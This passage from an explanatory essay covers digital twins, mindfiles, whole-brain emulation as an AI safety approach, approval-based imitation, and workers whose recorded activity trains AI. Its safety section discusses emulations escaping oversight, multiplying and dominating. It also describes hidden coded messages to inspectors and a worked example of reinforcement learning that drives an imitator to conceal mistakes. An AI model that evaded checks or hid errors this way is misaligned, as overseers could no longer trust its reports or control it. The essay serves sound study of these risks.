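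The two studies also used different questions. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people talk about when they tell their life story, whereas many of the questions in the 19 studies had little to do with the twins' records. Results from the economic games suggest that the choice of questions matters, because the interviews didn't help even Opus 5.5 predict people's choices in those games. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group's average choice for everyone.

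Models predict a person's views less accurately in new situations than on familiar topics. HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, uses interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6%. The participants matched their own answers 85.7% of the time. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but more rounds of interviewing made one smaller model slightly worse. On healthcare, GPT-4o was good at predicting which way someone's opinion would move if it moved (88.9%), but poor at predicting whether it would move (49.4%).

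Everyday messages may be a weaker source than interviews. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts didn't reliably reduce the error. GPT-4 and the other models they used are now old, so a current model might do better with the same posts.

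### Why a group is easier to predict than a person

Suppose accountants rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to drop a dishonest client. The average rating is 5, and individual ratings typically differ from it by 1.5. A model that answers 5 for everyone gets the average right but is typically wrong by 1.5 about each person. In a poll of 1,000 accountants, the individual differences would largely cancel, and the poll's average would typically be within 1.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.05 of the model's answer.

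Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning all the twins to different people would leave the group's results unchanged, but each twin would carry no information about the person it was assigned to. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average.

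*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested how well models match a person's own answers and the typical answers for that person's profile, using data on 14,000 Europeans. Two models received each person's profile, including country and personal values, and answered 15 questions about attitudes. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Profiles explained 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, so even a perfect estimate of the typical answer would correlate at only √0.192 ≈ 0.44 with individuals' answers. To do better, a digital twin needs information that the profile lacks.

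Simulating a group is easier than simulating a particular person, but it is still difficult. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, roughly the error expected from polling ten people. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

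### Why a good survey score says little about work

None of these experiments had a twin do anyone's job. A survey question offers a few possible answers, and a wrong one doesn't affect the next question, but a mistake in an accountant's monthly books can cause errors in later steps. The accountant's life story also contains little about how she recognises a false invoice.

A twin's skill comes mostly from the underlying model. If engineers made a twin of a trainee who didn't understand depreciation, the twin would probably still explain it well, just as the other twins knew how many African countries are in the United Nations. An employer might be pleased with that, but the twin would be a poor copy of the trainee. A low survey score also doesn't show that a twin would be bad at accounts. Companies that want to copy someone's work have more reason to record the work itself.

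### Mindfiles

The hope of rebuilding a person from records is older than language models. Martine Rothblatt, who leads the Terasem Movement, proposed in a 2007 lecture, published as Rothblatt (2008), that people could store digital reflections of their minds for future software to bring back to life. Rothblatt calls the collection of records a mindfile and the software mindware. Terasem runs two projects to develop the idea, LifeNaut and CyBeRev. On its page for Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human*, Macmillan describes a mindfile as "essentially a back-up copy of your mind" and tells regular social media users that they have already begun one.

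Even a recording of everything the accountant experienced and did in her life would hold too little information to determine her synapses, and a text backup would hold far less. If she spoke and wrote 20,000 words a day for 60 years, and someone saved every word, the text would hold about 4.4 billion bits at 10 bits per word. Ten bits is enough to pick each word from about 1,000 equally likely ones, which is a generous allowance because most words are easier to guess than that.

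Text: 20,000 × 365 × 60 × 10 ≈ 4.4 × 10^9 bits

Synapses: 10^14 × 1 bit = 10^14 bits

Even at one bit per synapse, just enough to record whether it is strong or weak, her brain holds about 23,000 times as much information as the text. Specifying which neurons each synapse connects could take about 27 more bits per synapse, raising the ratio to more than 600,000. A mindfile therefore isn't a backup in the way a brain scan might be.

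However, Rothblatt's proposal doesn't require it to be one. In Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, Rothblatt describes mindware as a program that already thinks and feels as people do. The mindfile is used only to adjust the program's settings, like sliders in editing software. A digital twin works in much the same way, with the language model as the mindware. Much of what is in a brain may be common to everyone or make no difference to behaviour, and 4.4 billion bits could specify a great many settings, so the calculation can't rule out this version.

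The experiments with twins are better evidence, and they suggest that twins are limited more by what people say than by how much they say. A fifth of a two-hour interview provided most of the benefit of the whole, and another sixty years of talk would repeat a lot. But it would also contain much that an interview misses, such as how the accountant handled particular clients, so a complete mindfile might produce a considerably better twin than any so far.

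Rothblatt suggested that two teams, each of two psychologists, judge whether the revived mind was the same as the original, with an agreement of 0.8 between them. A good enough imitation could pass this test, but it would lack the secrets in the accountant's sealed envelope, because a mindfile contains only what she recorded.

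## Whether copying people would make advanced AI safer

Some researchers want to copy human minds because they doubt that anyone can build a very capable mind from scratch and be sure what it will do. Nobody yet has a reliable method for alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment among the motives for emulating brains, alongside basic science and testing medical treatments.

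Arguments about this plan often treat three separate questions as one: whether a copied person would be safe to run, whether the copy would arrive in time to help with other advanced AI, and whether the attempt would change what else people build, even if nobody ever finished an emulation. Someone could fully trust a copied person and still oppose the research needed to make the copy.

### The case for starting with a person

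The designers of an AI built from scratch have to give it good goals. An emulated accountant would start with the goals she had in life, including her dislike of cheating clients, and nobody would have to write them down. Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). People have long experience of what makes other people lie, panic or give in to flattery.

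A project could also choose whom to copy. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends first deciding what the emulation is for, and treats safeguards for humanity as the most important thing the emulation could work on. The project could then test the emulated candidate more thoroughly than any employer can, by restarting her from the same saved state before each test so that she wouldn't remember the others. If she stayed honest in 1,000 staged temptations, the testers could be 95% confident that she would give in to fewer than about 3 in 1,000 temptations of the same kind. At the $40,000 an hour estimated earlier, 1,000 one-hour tests would cost $40 million.

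Emulations might also supply trusted labour when it is scarce. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion in which Anders Sandberg took part, considers copying alignment researchers and running them faster, so that safety work could keep up with AI without slowing AI down. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading side is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that side had emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safeguards.

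Emulated researchers would gain far less time on present hardware. An emulation on 20,000 chips could probably run at no more than five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 years of work. The computing would cost about $1.4 billion for each researcher, or $140 billion for a team of 100.

### One person with unusual power

Copying someone's values helps only if those values are good. *3. Uploading* points out that uploads aren't aligned with humanity, or even with each other, because humans aren't. The accountant may be honest partly because auditors, colleagues and courts would catch her if she weren't. A copy of her that could duplicate itself and think much faster than those people might escape their checks. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes how a single upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers.

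The 1,000 tests give limited reassurance about this, because a staged offer of power may not tempt her as real power would. Making more copies doesn't spread the risk either, because if she has a weakness that the tests missed, every copy has it too.

A copied person might also change. Salamon warns that emulated brains could quickly become inhuman once people start editing them to make them cleverer. Even an unedited copy could change if its rules for adjusting synapses were slightly wrong. The forum calculation of what emulation would cost compares this to long-term use of a drug, with the copy recognisably the same person but altered in learning, emotions and personality. It also gives a reason to doubt that emulations would be easier to trust than language models, which is that developers can already see more of what goes on inside the models and will have spent far more effort testing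 them.

Carboncopies sees no threat of large-scale violence from emulations. It argues that people mostly want ordinary pleasures, and that a truly evil emulation would be exposed by its power use and hardware purchases. The point about power is reasonable for now, because 20,000 H100 chips drawing up to 700 watts each would need up to 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But an emulation that earned money could rent computers openly, and cheaper hardware would make it less conspicuous.

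Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends largely on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. *Uploading Brain into Computer* also argues for doing the research early, while scarce computing power still acts as a brake. This conflicts with Salamon's hope for 4,000 years of careful thought, which depends on plentiful fast hardware. The same hardware would give that much time to anyone who stole a copy of an emulation.

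Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More emulations would then exist at the start, which would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, an emulation has to pay for its processing time, and can multiply only as fast as it can afford to. If processing time is easy to steal, an emulation could multiply at other people's expense, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise international politics. Publishing researchers' methods and software makes emulation safer if the computers that run it are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they aren't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing, so their advice depends on defenders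 staying ahead of attackers.

### Copies of one person acting together

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to prevent drift. An organisation saves the accountant in a state that tests have shown to be loyal. It makes as many copies as it needs, deletes each one after a short period of work, and replaces it with a fresh copy of the saved state, so that no copy runs long enough to change its mind. A copy that has to learn something first can be saved again afterwards, although this presumably allows a little drift each time.

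The method works best with copies who accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups, because they could discard tired workers and failed experiments without resistance.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, the loss would be much like the daily deletion and replacement of its members, and it could make new copies on the captured hardware.

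The same loyalty could make treaties easier to enforce. Suppose two hostile states agree not to develop a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of an emulation it trusts to a joint inspection team, which runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. The inspectors can send only short, public messages, which makes it difficult to hide coded information in them, and the program regularly resets the inspectors to saved versions. Each state could therefore let them look almost anywhere without much fear that they would pass its secrets to the other state.

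A country could have one loyal official for every other resident. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. He thinks superorganisms would make a single world power more likely, which would reduce the risk from unrestrained competition but increase the risk that one set of bad values prevails permanently. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could ask a preserved mind what it thought of later choices, so a founder's wishes might guide an institution long after the founder's death.

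Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Companies and armies create strong loyalty in small teams but much less across a whole nation, which suggests that shared values get harder to achieve as groups grow. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. A superorganism that kept returning to one saved copy of an accountant's mind could also lose what her other copies had learned in different jobs, because there may be no way to merge their minds.

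Hanson thinks that contracts, property rights and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An agreement made before a copy is created could require it to stop running when it can no longer pay for its computing. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other people. He therefore expects organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but doesn't expect any to come close to ruling the world.

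Hanson's argument is stronger for business than for government. A company that wastes what its workers learn will lose customers to one that doesn't. But a dictator who wants a reliable police force may not care whether it innovates, and would still have a use for officers who never change their minds.

Testing copies in secret and deleting them would be hard to defend if the copies can suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both the mistreatment of such systems and the danger they pose.

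### Whether a copy would arrive in time

Most forecasts have advanced AI arriving well before a human emulation, which would probably take more than another year to build even with that AI's help. The plan therefore seems to need either a long stall in AI progress or an agreement to hold AI back while an emulation is developed. The forum calculation multiplies two guesses, a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and a 10% chance that, if so, governments could agree on a pause, to get a 1% chance of both.

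Emulations would also be scarce and expensive. In the calculation, the world's supply of AI chips reaches the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that supply could run 20 emulations, or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading language model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy. An hour of work from an emulation running at five times human speed would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Hiring trusted people would therefore be a better way to get reliable human judgement during those years.

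Salamon considers using a limited, partly controlled AI to build emulations, which would then help design a more capable AI. This would fit the forecasts better than building emulations first. But it assumes that people can control the limited AI while it does very difficult science, and that nobody builds a more capable one in the meantime.

### Whether the research would speed up other AI

An essay on an internet forum accepts that a finished human emulation would be well worth its risks, and argues that trying to make one is harmful anyway. Its argument goes roughly like this:

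1. An emulation has to reproduce many different things about a brain, such as how each kind of neuron responds and how synapses change. Some are much easier to work out than others, so researchers will master them gradually over many years.
2. Long before they master the last one, they will be able to make partial emulations. One might reproduce how a patch of cortex learns, for example.
3. A partial emulation can be powerful without being humane, because the features that make a brain good at learning are probably not all the same ones that make a person kind.
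4. AI companies are better than brain researchers at turning such discoveries into more capable systems, and they will do so.
5. More capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely while nobody knows how to align it.

If all this is right, the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and it is much more likely to stop partway. Salamon had noticed part of this problem. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she was unsure which they would speed up more.

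The essay also discusses some possible ways around the problem. A secret project could keep its partial results to itself, but according to the essay, such a large and lengthy effort would probably leak. A project could leave out the rules by which synapses change, but the resulting frozen copy would, in the essay's view, be about as useful as a language model. A project could also use machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain, but that would make the copy more capable and less human, which would weaken the reason for trusting it.

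Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene reached a different conclusion, that emulation research might not do much to speed up AI. Emulation, like Hanson's porting, doesn't require anyone to understand the brain's algorithms. The essay argues in response that copying without that understanding is possible in principle but won't work in practice. The worm models support this argument, since their makers had to estimate a great deal that scans hadn't shown.

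A researcher who replied to the essay agreed about projects that aim at full emulation, but made an exception for wiring maps. AI developers would most like to copy the way the cortex learns. That seems to be similar throughout the cortex, so small studies of a single patch already reveal most of what a whole-brain map could show about it. Innate drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Laboratories describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing 3,000 would take 300 years. A full map would show which groups to study first, and what researchers learned might help them give an AI kinder motives without making it more capable.

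The essay's author was not persuaded. People have often accepted slightly faster AI progress for the sake of safety research, with bad results in the author's view, and funders have been poor at telling which projects were worth it. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it doesn't show what is wrong with this one.

The forum calculation from 2026 tries to put a number on the harm. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, since few recent advances in machine learning owed much to brains. It also estimates that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would therefore bring advanced AI forward by

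0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days,

with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

This calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience, whereas the essay's concern is a project that gets unusually far. It does include a rare breakthrough, with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something worth five years of AI progress. On those numbers, spending $100 million would have about a 1 in 700 chance of causing the jump (0.02 × 0.07). On average, that brings AI forward by two or three days, but if the discovery happened, AI would arrive five years sooner.

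The expected benefit is small too. The same author estimates that $100 million would bring a human emulation forward by about nine days. The spillover argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose a particular grant at that scale, but a better reason to worry about a very large project or one that tries to find out how the brain learns. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million, where a neuroscientist talks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

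### Predicting what a person would approve of

Imitating a person does not require waiting for a brain scan. If an emulation is useful because it does what a trustworthy person would do, a system that predicted that person accurately enough might serve instead. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats emulation as proof that the general idea can work. A faster copy of someone would be more capable than the original and have almost the same goals, although it might turn against the original if forced to work constantly.

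Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, has proposed several such systems. In 2012 he suggested defining an AI's goals as whatever a person would decide on after reflecting for an extremely long time in a simulated environment. In 2014 he proposed an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. This differs from copying what the overseer does, because the accountant might skip a check when busy that she would want done on reflection.

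Nobody has a recording of the accountant after 1,000 years of thought, so there is nothing to train such a predictor on. Christiano's later work builds long thought out of short pieces. A model learns to predict what she would say after one hour, and during that hour she may pass smaller questions to other copies of the model. If each copy can ask ten questions, and the questions go through five levels, the answer draws on

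1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 hours

of her thinking, or more than five working years, though no copy ever has to imitate her for longer than an hour.

The main doubt is whether hard problems can be divided like this. Checking a company's invoices is easy to divide, but her hunch about a nervous client may depend on noticing several things at once, and no single copy would see them all. The copies would also share her blind spots, so consulting more copies wouldn't correct them.

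Another difficulty is that predicting a person can require predicting the world around her. If the accountant's next email depends on a phone call that isn't in the data, the model has to infer what the caller said, and so becomes partly a model of the caller. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes this as the biggest obstacle to its proposal. The model would have to learn in a carefully constructed environment where the data included everything that influenced her, and the essay leaves open how hard that would be to arrange.

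A model that predicts a person well can also behave unlike that person in new situations, as Centaur did when it had to play by itself. This problem would be worst for a safety system, because nobody has observed the accountant in the situations that matter most, such as being offered control of a power grid.

Training for results can change an imitator even in familiar situations. Engineers often apply reinforcement learning to a model that imitates people, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation. Under that rule, the ideal outcome of training is

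new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward for the action and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model move further from the person.

Suppose the accountant would hide a mistake in the books in one month out of 1,000, and her imitator does the same. The reward is a client's satisfaction score, which is 5 points higher when the books look clean. Training raises the rate of hidden mistakes from 0.1% to 13% with β = 1, and to 96% with β = 0.5. The trained model still does only things she might have done, but with β = 0.5 it hides mistakes almost every month, which is among the rarest and worst things she would do.

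Christiano's proposal would replace the client's score with the accountant's own considered approval. That works if she would find the hidden mistake by thinking at length about the month's books, because the model would then score badly for hiding it. If the model hid the mistake too well for her to find, her approval would reward the concealment just as the client's score did.

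## Workers who teach AI their jobs: recording, incentives, pay and ownership

An employer can capture an accountant's skills by recording her at her desk, without scanning her brain. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would log their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and what was on their screens. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was imitation learning with Meta's employees as the demonstrators. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta told staff in the internal announcement that AI models were good at research and coding but still couldn't do some basic computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

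### Meta's recordings

When one employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which cites reporting by The Verge. In a memo, Bosworth had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. They also worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

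Reports differ on the size of the petition that followed, mostly because people kept signing it. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported more than 1,500 signatures on 3 June. *Training Your Replacement*, by the economists Gans and Landry (2026), gives more than 1,600, and by September the reported figure was more than 1,800.

In early June, in response to the petition, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could see the recorded data, including private conversations. This security failure led Meta to pause the whole programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta says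 the programme is suspended, not cancelled, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Accounts conflict on whether any model learned from the data, and Meta hasn't explained how it used them.

Many other employers already have similar records. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 75% collected data by doing so. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. Most of these firms presumably started monitoring to supervise people or protect their systems, but they could use the same recordings to train a model.

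### A colleague turned into instructions

Messages and documents can be useful without training a model on them. An AI agent can read a "skill", a folder of written instructions for a particular kind of task, before it starts work. In 2026 a Chinese project called colleague.skill offered to make such a folder from a co-worker's work messages and documents. A language model condenses them into instructions on what the person does, how they do it and how they talk to people. As with the digital twins made from interviews, the record goes into the model's context.

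The accountant's folder might contain the line "If unpaid invoices grow faster than sales, ask for a list of overdue customers before approving the accounts." An agent could follow that immediately, but the folder wouldn't include her hunch about the nervous client unless she had written it down.

Another developer responded with an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a worker's instructions so that they still look complete but lose most of what made them useful. The line about overdue customers might become "Review unpaid invoices carefully and follow up where appropriate." A manager who doesn't know the job would have trouble telling the two versions apart, and the accountant could still do her work as well as before.

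### Professionals paid for examples

AI companies also buy examples from people who agree to provide them. Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* (2026) describes a large market for contractors whose work includes recording their screens while they complete tasks, judging models' answers and writing reports. Buyers include Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and firms that recruit the workers include Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake. Investors recently valued Mercor at $20 billion.

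Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $133 per contractor per day. In 2025 the company gave its average rate as about $85 an hour. If that rate still holds, the average contractor works about an hour and a half a day, so for most of them this is a side job or an occasional one. But fewer than 30,000 may work on a typical day, because The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 people over all of 2025. In that case, those who do work earn more than $133 a day on average.

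A company that pays people for training examples may still receive examples made by AI. OpenAI was paying contractors for human judgement, but Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and check them for this kind of AI use.

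Robots need recorded demonstrations, because people seldom write down how they move their hands. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that workers in southern India at the data company Objectways had folded towels repeatedly with cameras strapped to their heads. The videos show the task from roughly where a robot's cameras would be. The job requires much less training than accountancy, and people in many countries could do it, so the workers have little power to negotiate higher pay.

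### What Taylor's stopwatch couldn't get

Employers have tried to extract knowledge from workers before. Sarah O'Connor's Financial Times column, republished in The Straits Times as *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), compares the present effort with the time studies of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer. In the early twentieth century Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every step of every job. Managers then told each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated losing control over their work, and strikes broke out where employers introduced Taylor's methods.

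O'Connor thinks the comparison fails because an AI system needs the worker's active help. Her best example is Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm that wanted models to pick out the news stories and financial documents relevant to its decisions. Leading models got this right only about half the time. Better prompts didn't help, because the experts couldn't put much of their judgement into words. Bridgewater then had its experts help fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on the firm's own data, and accuracy rose to about 85%. Ford similarly rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality checks.

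Meta's programme was much more like timing workers with a stopwatch than O'Connor's argument allows, because it needed no help from them and at first they could not refuse it. Whether an employer needs consent seems to depend on what it wants to copy. A log of clicks is enough to teach a model to use dropdown menus, but to learn an accountant's reasons, the employer has to ask her or have her label examples.

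The comparison also fails in two ways that leave the worker worse off. Taylor had to turn a skill into rules before he could pass it on, so workers kept whatever they couldn't explain. The Bridgewater model learned from examples, so the experts never had to state their rules. Taylor's instructions also still needed a person to carry them out, whereas a company that has trained a model on the accountant's judgement can run as many copies as it likes.

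O'Connor expects people with hard-to-explain skills to have much more bargaining power over the next few years than they might think. That is plausible where few people have the skill and the employer can tell good help from bad. Being unable to tell is a problem for the employer too, and Gans and Landry have worked out what the employer might lose.

### Why dismissal stops working as a threat

Their model builds on one that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. An employer can't watch a worker all the time, so it pays her somewhat more than the least she would accept. She then has something to lose if it catches her shirking and dismisses her. Economists use the word "rent" for how much more the job is worth to her than her next best alternative.

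Gans and Landry add an AI system that can learn the job from her, and the job ends when the system's training is complete. She now has three choices. She can shirk, which takes no effort, produces nothing and doesn't train the system. She can work and cooperate, which produces output and also trains the system. Or she can work but obstruct the training, for instance by leaving exceptions unlabelled or dealing with clients over the phone. Obstructing takes the same effort and produces the same output as cooperating, but gives the system nothing to learn from.

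Suppose the effort of doing accounts is worth $2,000 a month to her, so she would need at least that much to bother. If she shirks, the firm catches her after two months on average, a rate of 0.5 a month. Without AI, shirking saves her $2,000 a month and puts the whole value of the job at risk at a rate of 0.5 a month. She will therefore work only if the job is worth at least

$2,000 / 0.5 = $4,000

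to her. If she values money a month from now 1% less than money today, a wage of $2,040 a month is enough, because the extra $40 a month, continued indefinitely, is worth $4,000.

Now the firm installs a system that would take ten months to train on average, a rate of 0.1 a month. If she works and cooperates, she risks finishing the training and losing the job. If she shirks, she avoids that risk as well as the effort. With a job worth $4,000, shirking now saves her $2,000 plus 0.1 × $4,000, or $2,400 a month, while the threat of dismissal still costs her only $2,000. Dismissal deters her less because doing the work well would also end the job. To restore the balance, the firm has to make the job worth

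$2,000 / (0.5 − 0.1) = $5,000.

The wage then rises to $2,550, partly to provide this larger rent and partly because the job probably won't last. The accountant is better off than she would be without the AI, even though the firm is using it to replace her.

Obstruction sets a second limit. If the firm catches obstruction after five months on average, a rate of 0.2 a month, the worker will obstruct any training that would finish in less than five months. A raise doesn't change this, because she loses the job both when she is caught and when the training ends, so making the job more valuable increases both losses in proportion.

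| Average time to train the system | Value of the job to her, wages only | Monthly wage, wages only | Monthly wage with a $4,000 completion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $4,000 | $2,040 | n/a |
| 10 months | $5,000 | $2,550 | $2,040 |
| 5 months | $6,667 | $3,400 | $2,040 |
| 4 months | Nothing is enough | Nothing is enough | $2,040 |

The firm might choose to train the system even more slowly, because beyond some speed the worker's rent rises faster than the total gain from training. So a system that could learn the job in four months might take five or ten.

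In the remedy shown in the last column of the table, the firm pays her $4,000 when training is complete. This equals the value of the job she loses, so she no longer has a reason to delay. The wage goes back to $2,040, and the firm can train the system as fast as the technology allows. But she also no longer gains from the AI, so she might reasonably prefer slower training with the higher wage.

Gans and Landry derive two stranger results for systems whose learning speed is fixed. Suppose the accountant produces only $2,020 a month, less than the $2,040 the firm would have to pay her without AI. The firm ordinarily wouldn't hire her, but it might do so for $2,550 if she was also building a valuable system. The job would then exist only because the firm planned to automate it. A faster system could have the opposite effect. If the wage needed to keep her honest was too high, the firm would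 hire nobody, and the job would disappear even though the system had never learned to do it. This second result presumably holds only if the firm can't switch the system off and convince her that it is off.

### Where the model fits

This argument is theoretical, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*. It doesn't measure how often workers resist, and many AI projects change a job without ending it. If the accountant expected to keep her job and supervise the system, most of the dilemma would go away.

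Some evidence suggests that people react as the theory expects. Cullen and colleagues randomly assigned American workers on a survey platform to watch one of two videos about AI at work. Only one explained that companies could train AI on records of people's work, including the participants' own survey answers. In the 2026 version of the study, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw this explanation refused $10 for their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. Many of these people earn money from surveys, so a system that answered surveys would compete with them directly, which makes the experiment a small but real case of training one's replacement. The 25% who refused without the explanation must have had other reasons, perhaps privacy.

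In the same research, 91% of workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. The most common were communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation. This supports Gans and Landry's assumption that workers can obstruct without producing less. However, the workers were only describing what they could do, and many would probably never do it.

The assumption most likely to fail in a large company is that the system can't be trained without this particular worker. Suppose Meta-style recordings of her colleagues would train the system in ten months whatever she did. Shirking or obstructing would then gain her no extra time in the job, so the rent needed to keep her working would fall back to $4,000. The firm would still pay $2,440 a month, because the job is likely to be short, but she would be no better off than without the AI. A worker has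 the power described in the model only if she knows something her colleagues don't, or if she and her colleagues all hold back together.

The OpenAI contractors fall between the model's categories. They saved themselves effort, as shirkers do, but handed in something that looked like work. They probably wanted to get paid sooner rather than to protect their jobs, so a completion bonus might have made them hurry even more.

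The worker also has to believe that the firm will pay the bonus. Once the system works, the firm saves money by denying that her help completed it, as Gans and Landry acknowledge. A payment due when the job ended for any reason would be easier to enforce, but it would also reward the accountant if the firm dismissed her for shirking. A better trigger might be one an outsider can verify, such as the firm closing her position within a year of the recording. Even that wouldn't help if the firm kept her position and closed her colleagues' instead.

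Cullen and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result about wages because in their model the firm and its workers bargain again after the system has learned. By then the firm can get some of the work done without them, so it offers less. Workers who foresee this hold back what they know, sometimes so much that even the firm would have done better to promise not to use their data. The two models are compatible, since the accountant's wage could rise while the system was learning from her and then, if she kept her job, fall once it had finished.

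### Teaching a copy of one's own

Some workers might want an AI copy of themselves. A freelance accountant, for example, could take on more clients if an AI system drafted reports in her style. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker who decides how much to invest in such an "AI twin", knowing that it may help her now and replace her later. Unlike in Gans and Landry's model, the worker trains the twin before the firm offers her a contract.

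Wu and Sundararajan find that workers have the best reasons to train a twin on tasks with high verifiability, meaning a non-expert can easily tell whether the result is good, and low editability, meaning a person can't easily improve what the AI produced. Matching a company's books to its bank statement might be an example, since anyone can see whether the totals agree and there is little to improve. By contrast, a letter to an anxious client is easy to edit, but a manager without the worker's experience might not notice that the tone was wrong.

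A worker also has less reason to teach the twin a task if the results can be checked and a mistake would do little harm, because the employer may then let the twin do it alone. So the accountant might sensibly hand over the checking of large payments before expense claims, because the firm will want a person to remain responsible for large payments.

This is a problem for employers because AI tends to raise productivity more overall on tasks with high editability, according to the studies that Wu and Sundararajan reviewed. Workers' incentives are therefore weakest on some of the tasks where a good twin would help most. In the model, workers also hold back some of the possible improvement to protect their bargaining power, much as they do in the model by Cullen and colleagues.

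### What a share of the revenue would come to

Another question is whether workers should keep earning money after the system has learned from them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that companies should make small payments to people whenever their data prove useful. In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Lanier and three colleagues developed the idea in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They objected that technology companies treat users' data as a by-product they can collect for free. In their view, people who thought of producing data as work could expect wages for it, take more care over its quality, and form unions to bargain over it.

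Payments for general writing would be tiny. Suppose an AI company trains a model on 10 trillion words, including a million that the accountant posted online, and sets aside $1 billion a year for the writers. Her share by word count would be one ten-millionth, or $100 a year.

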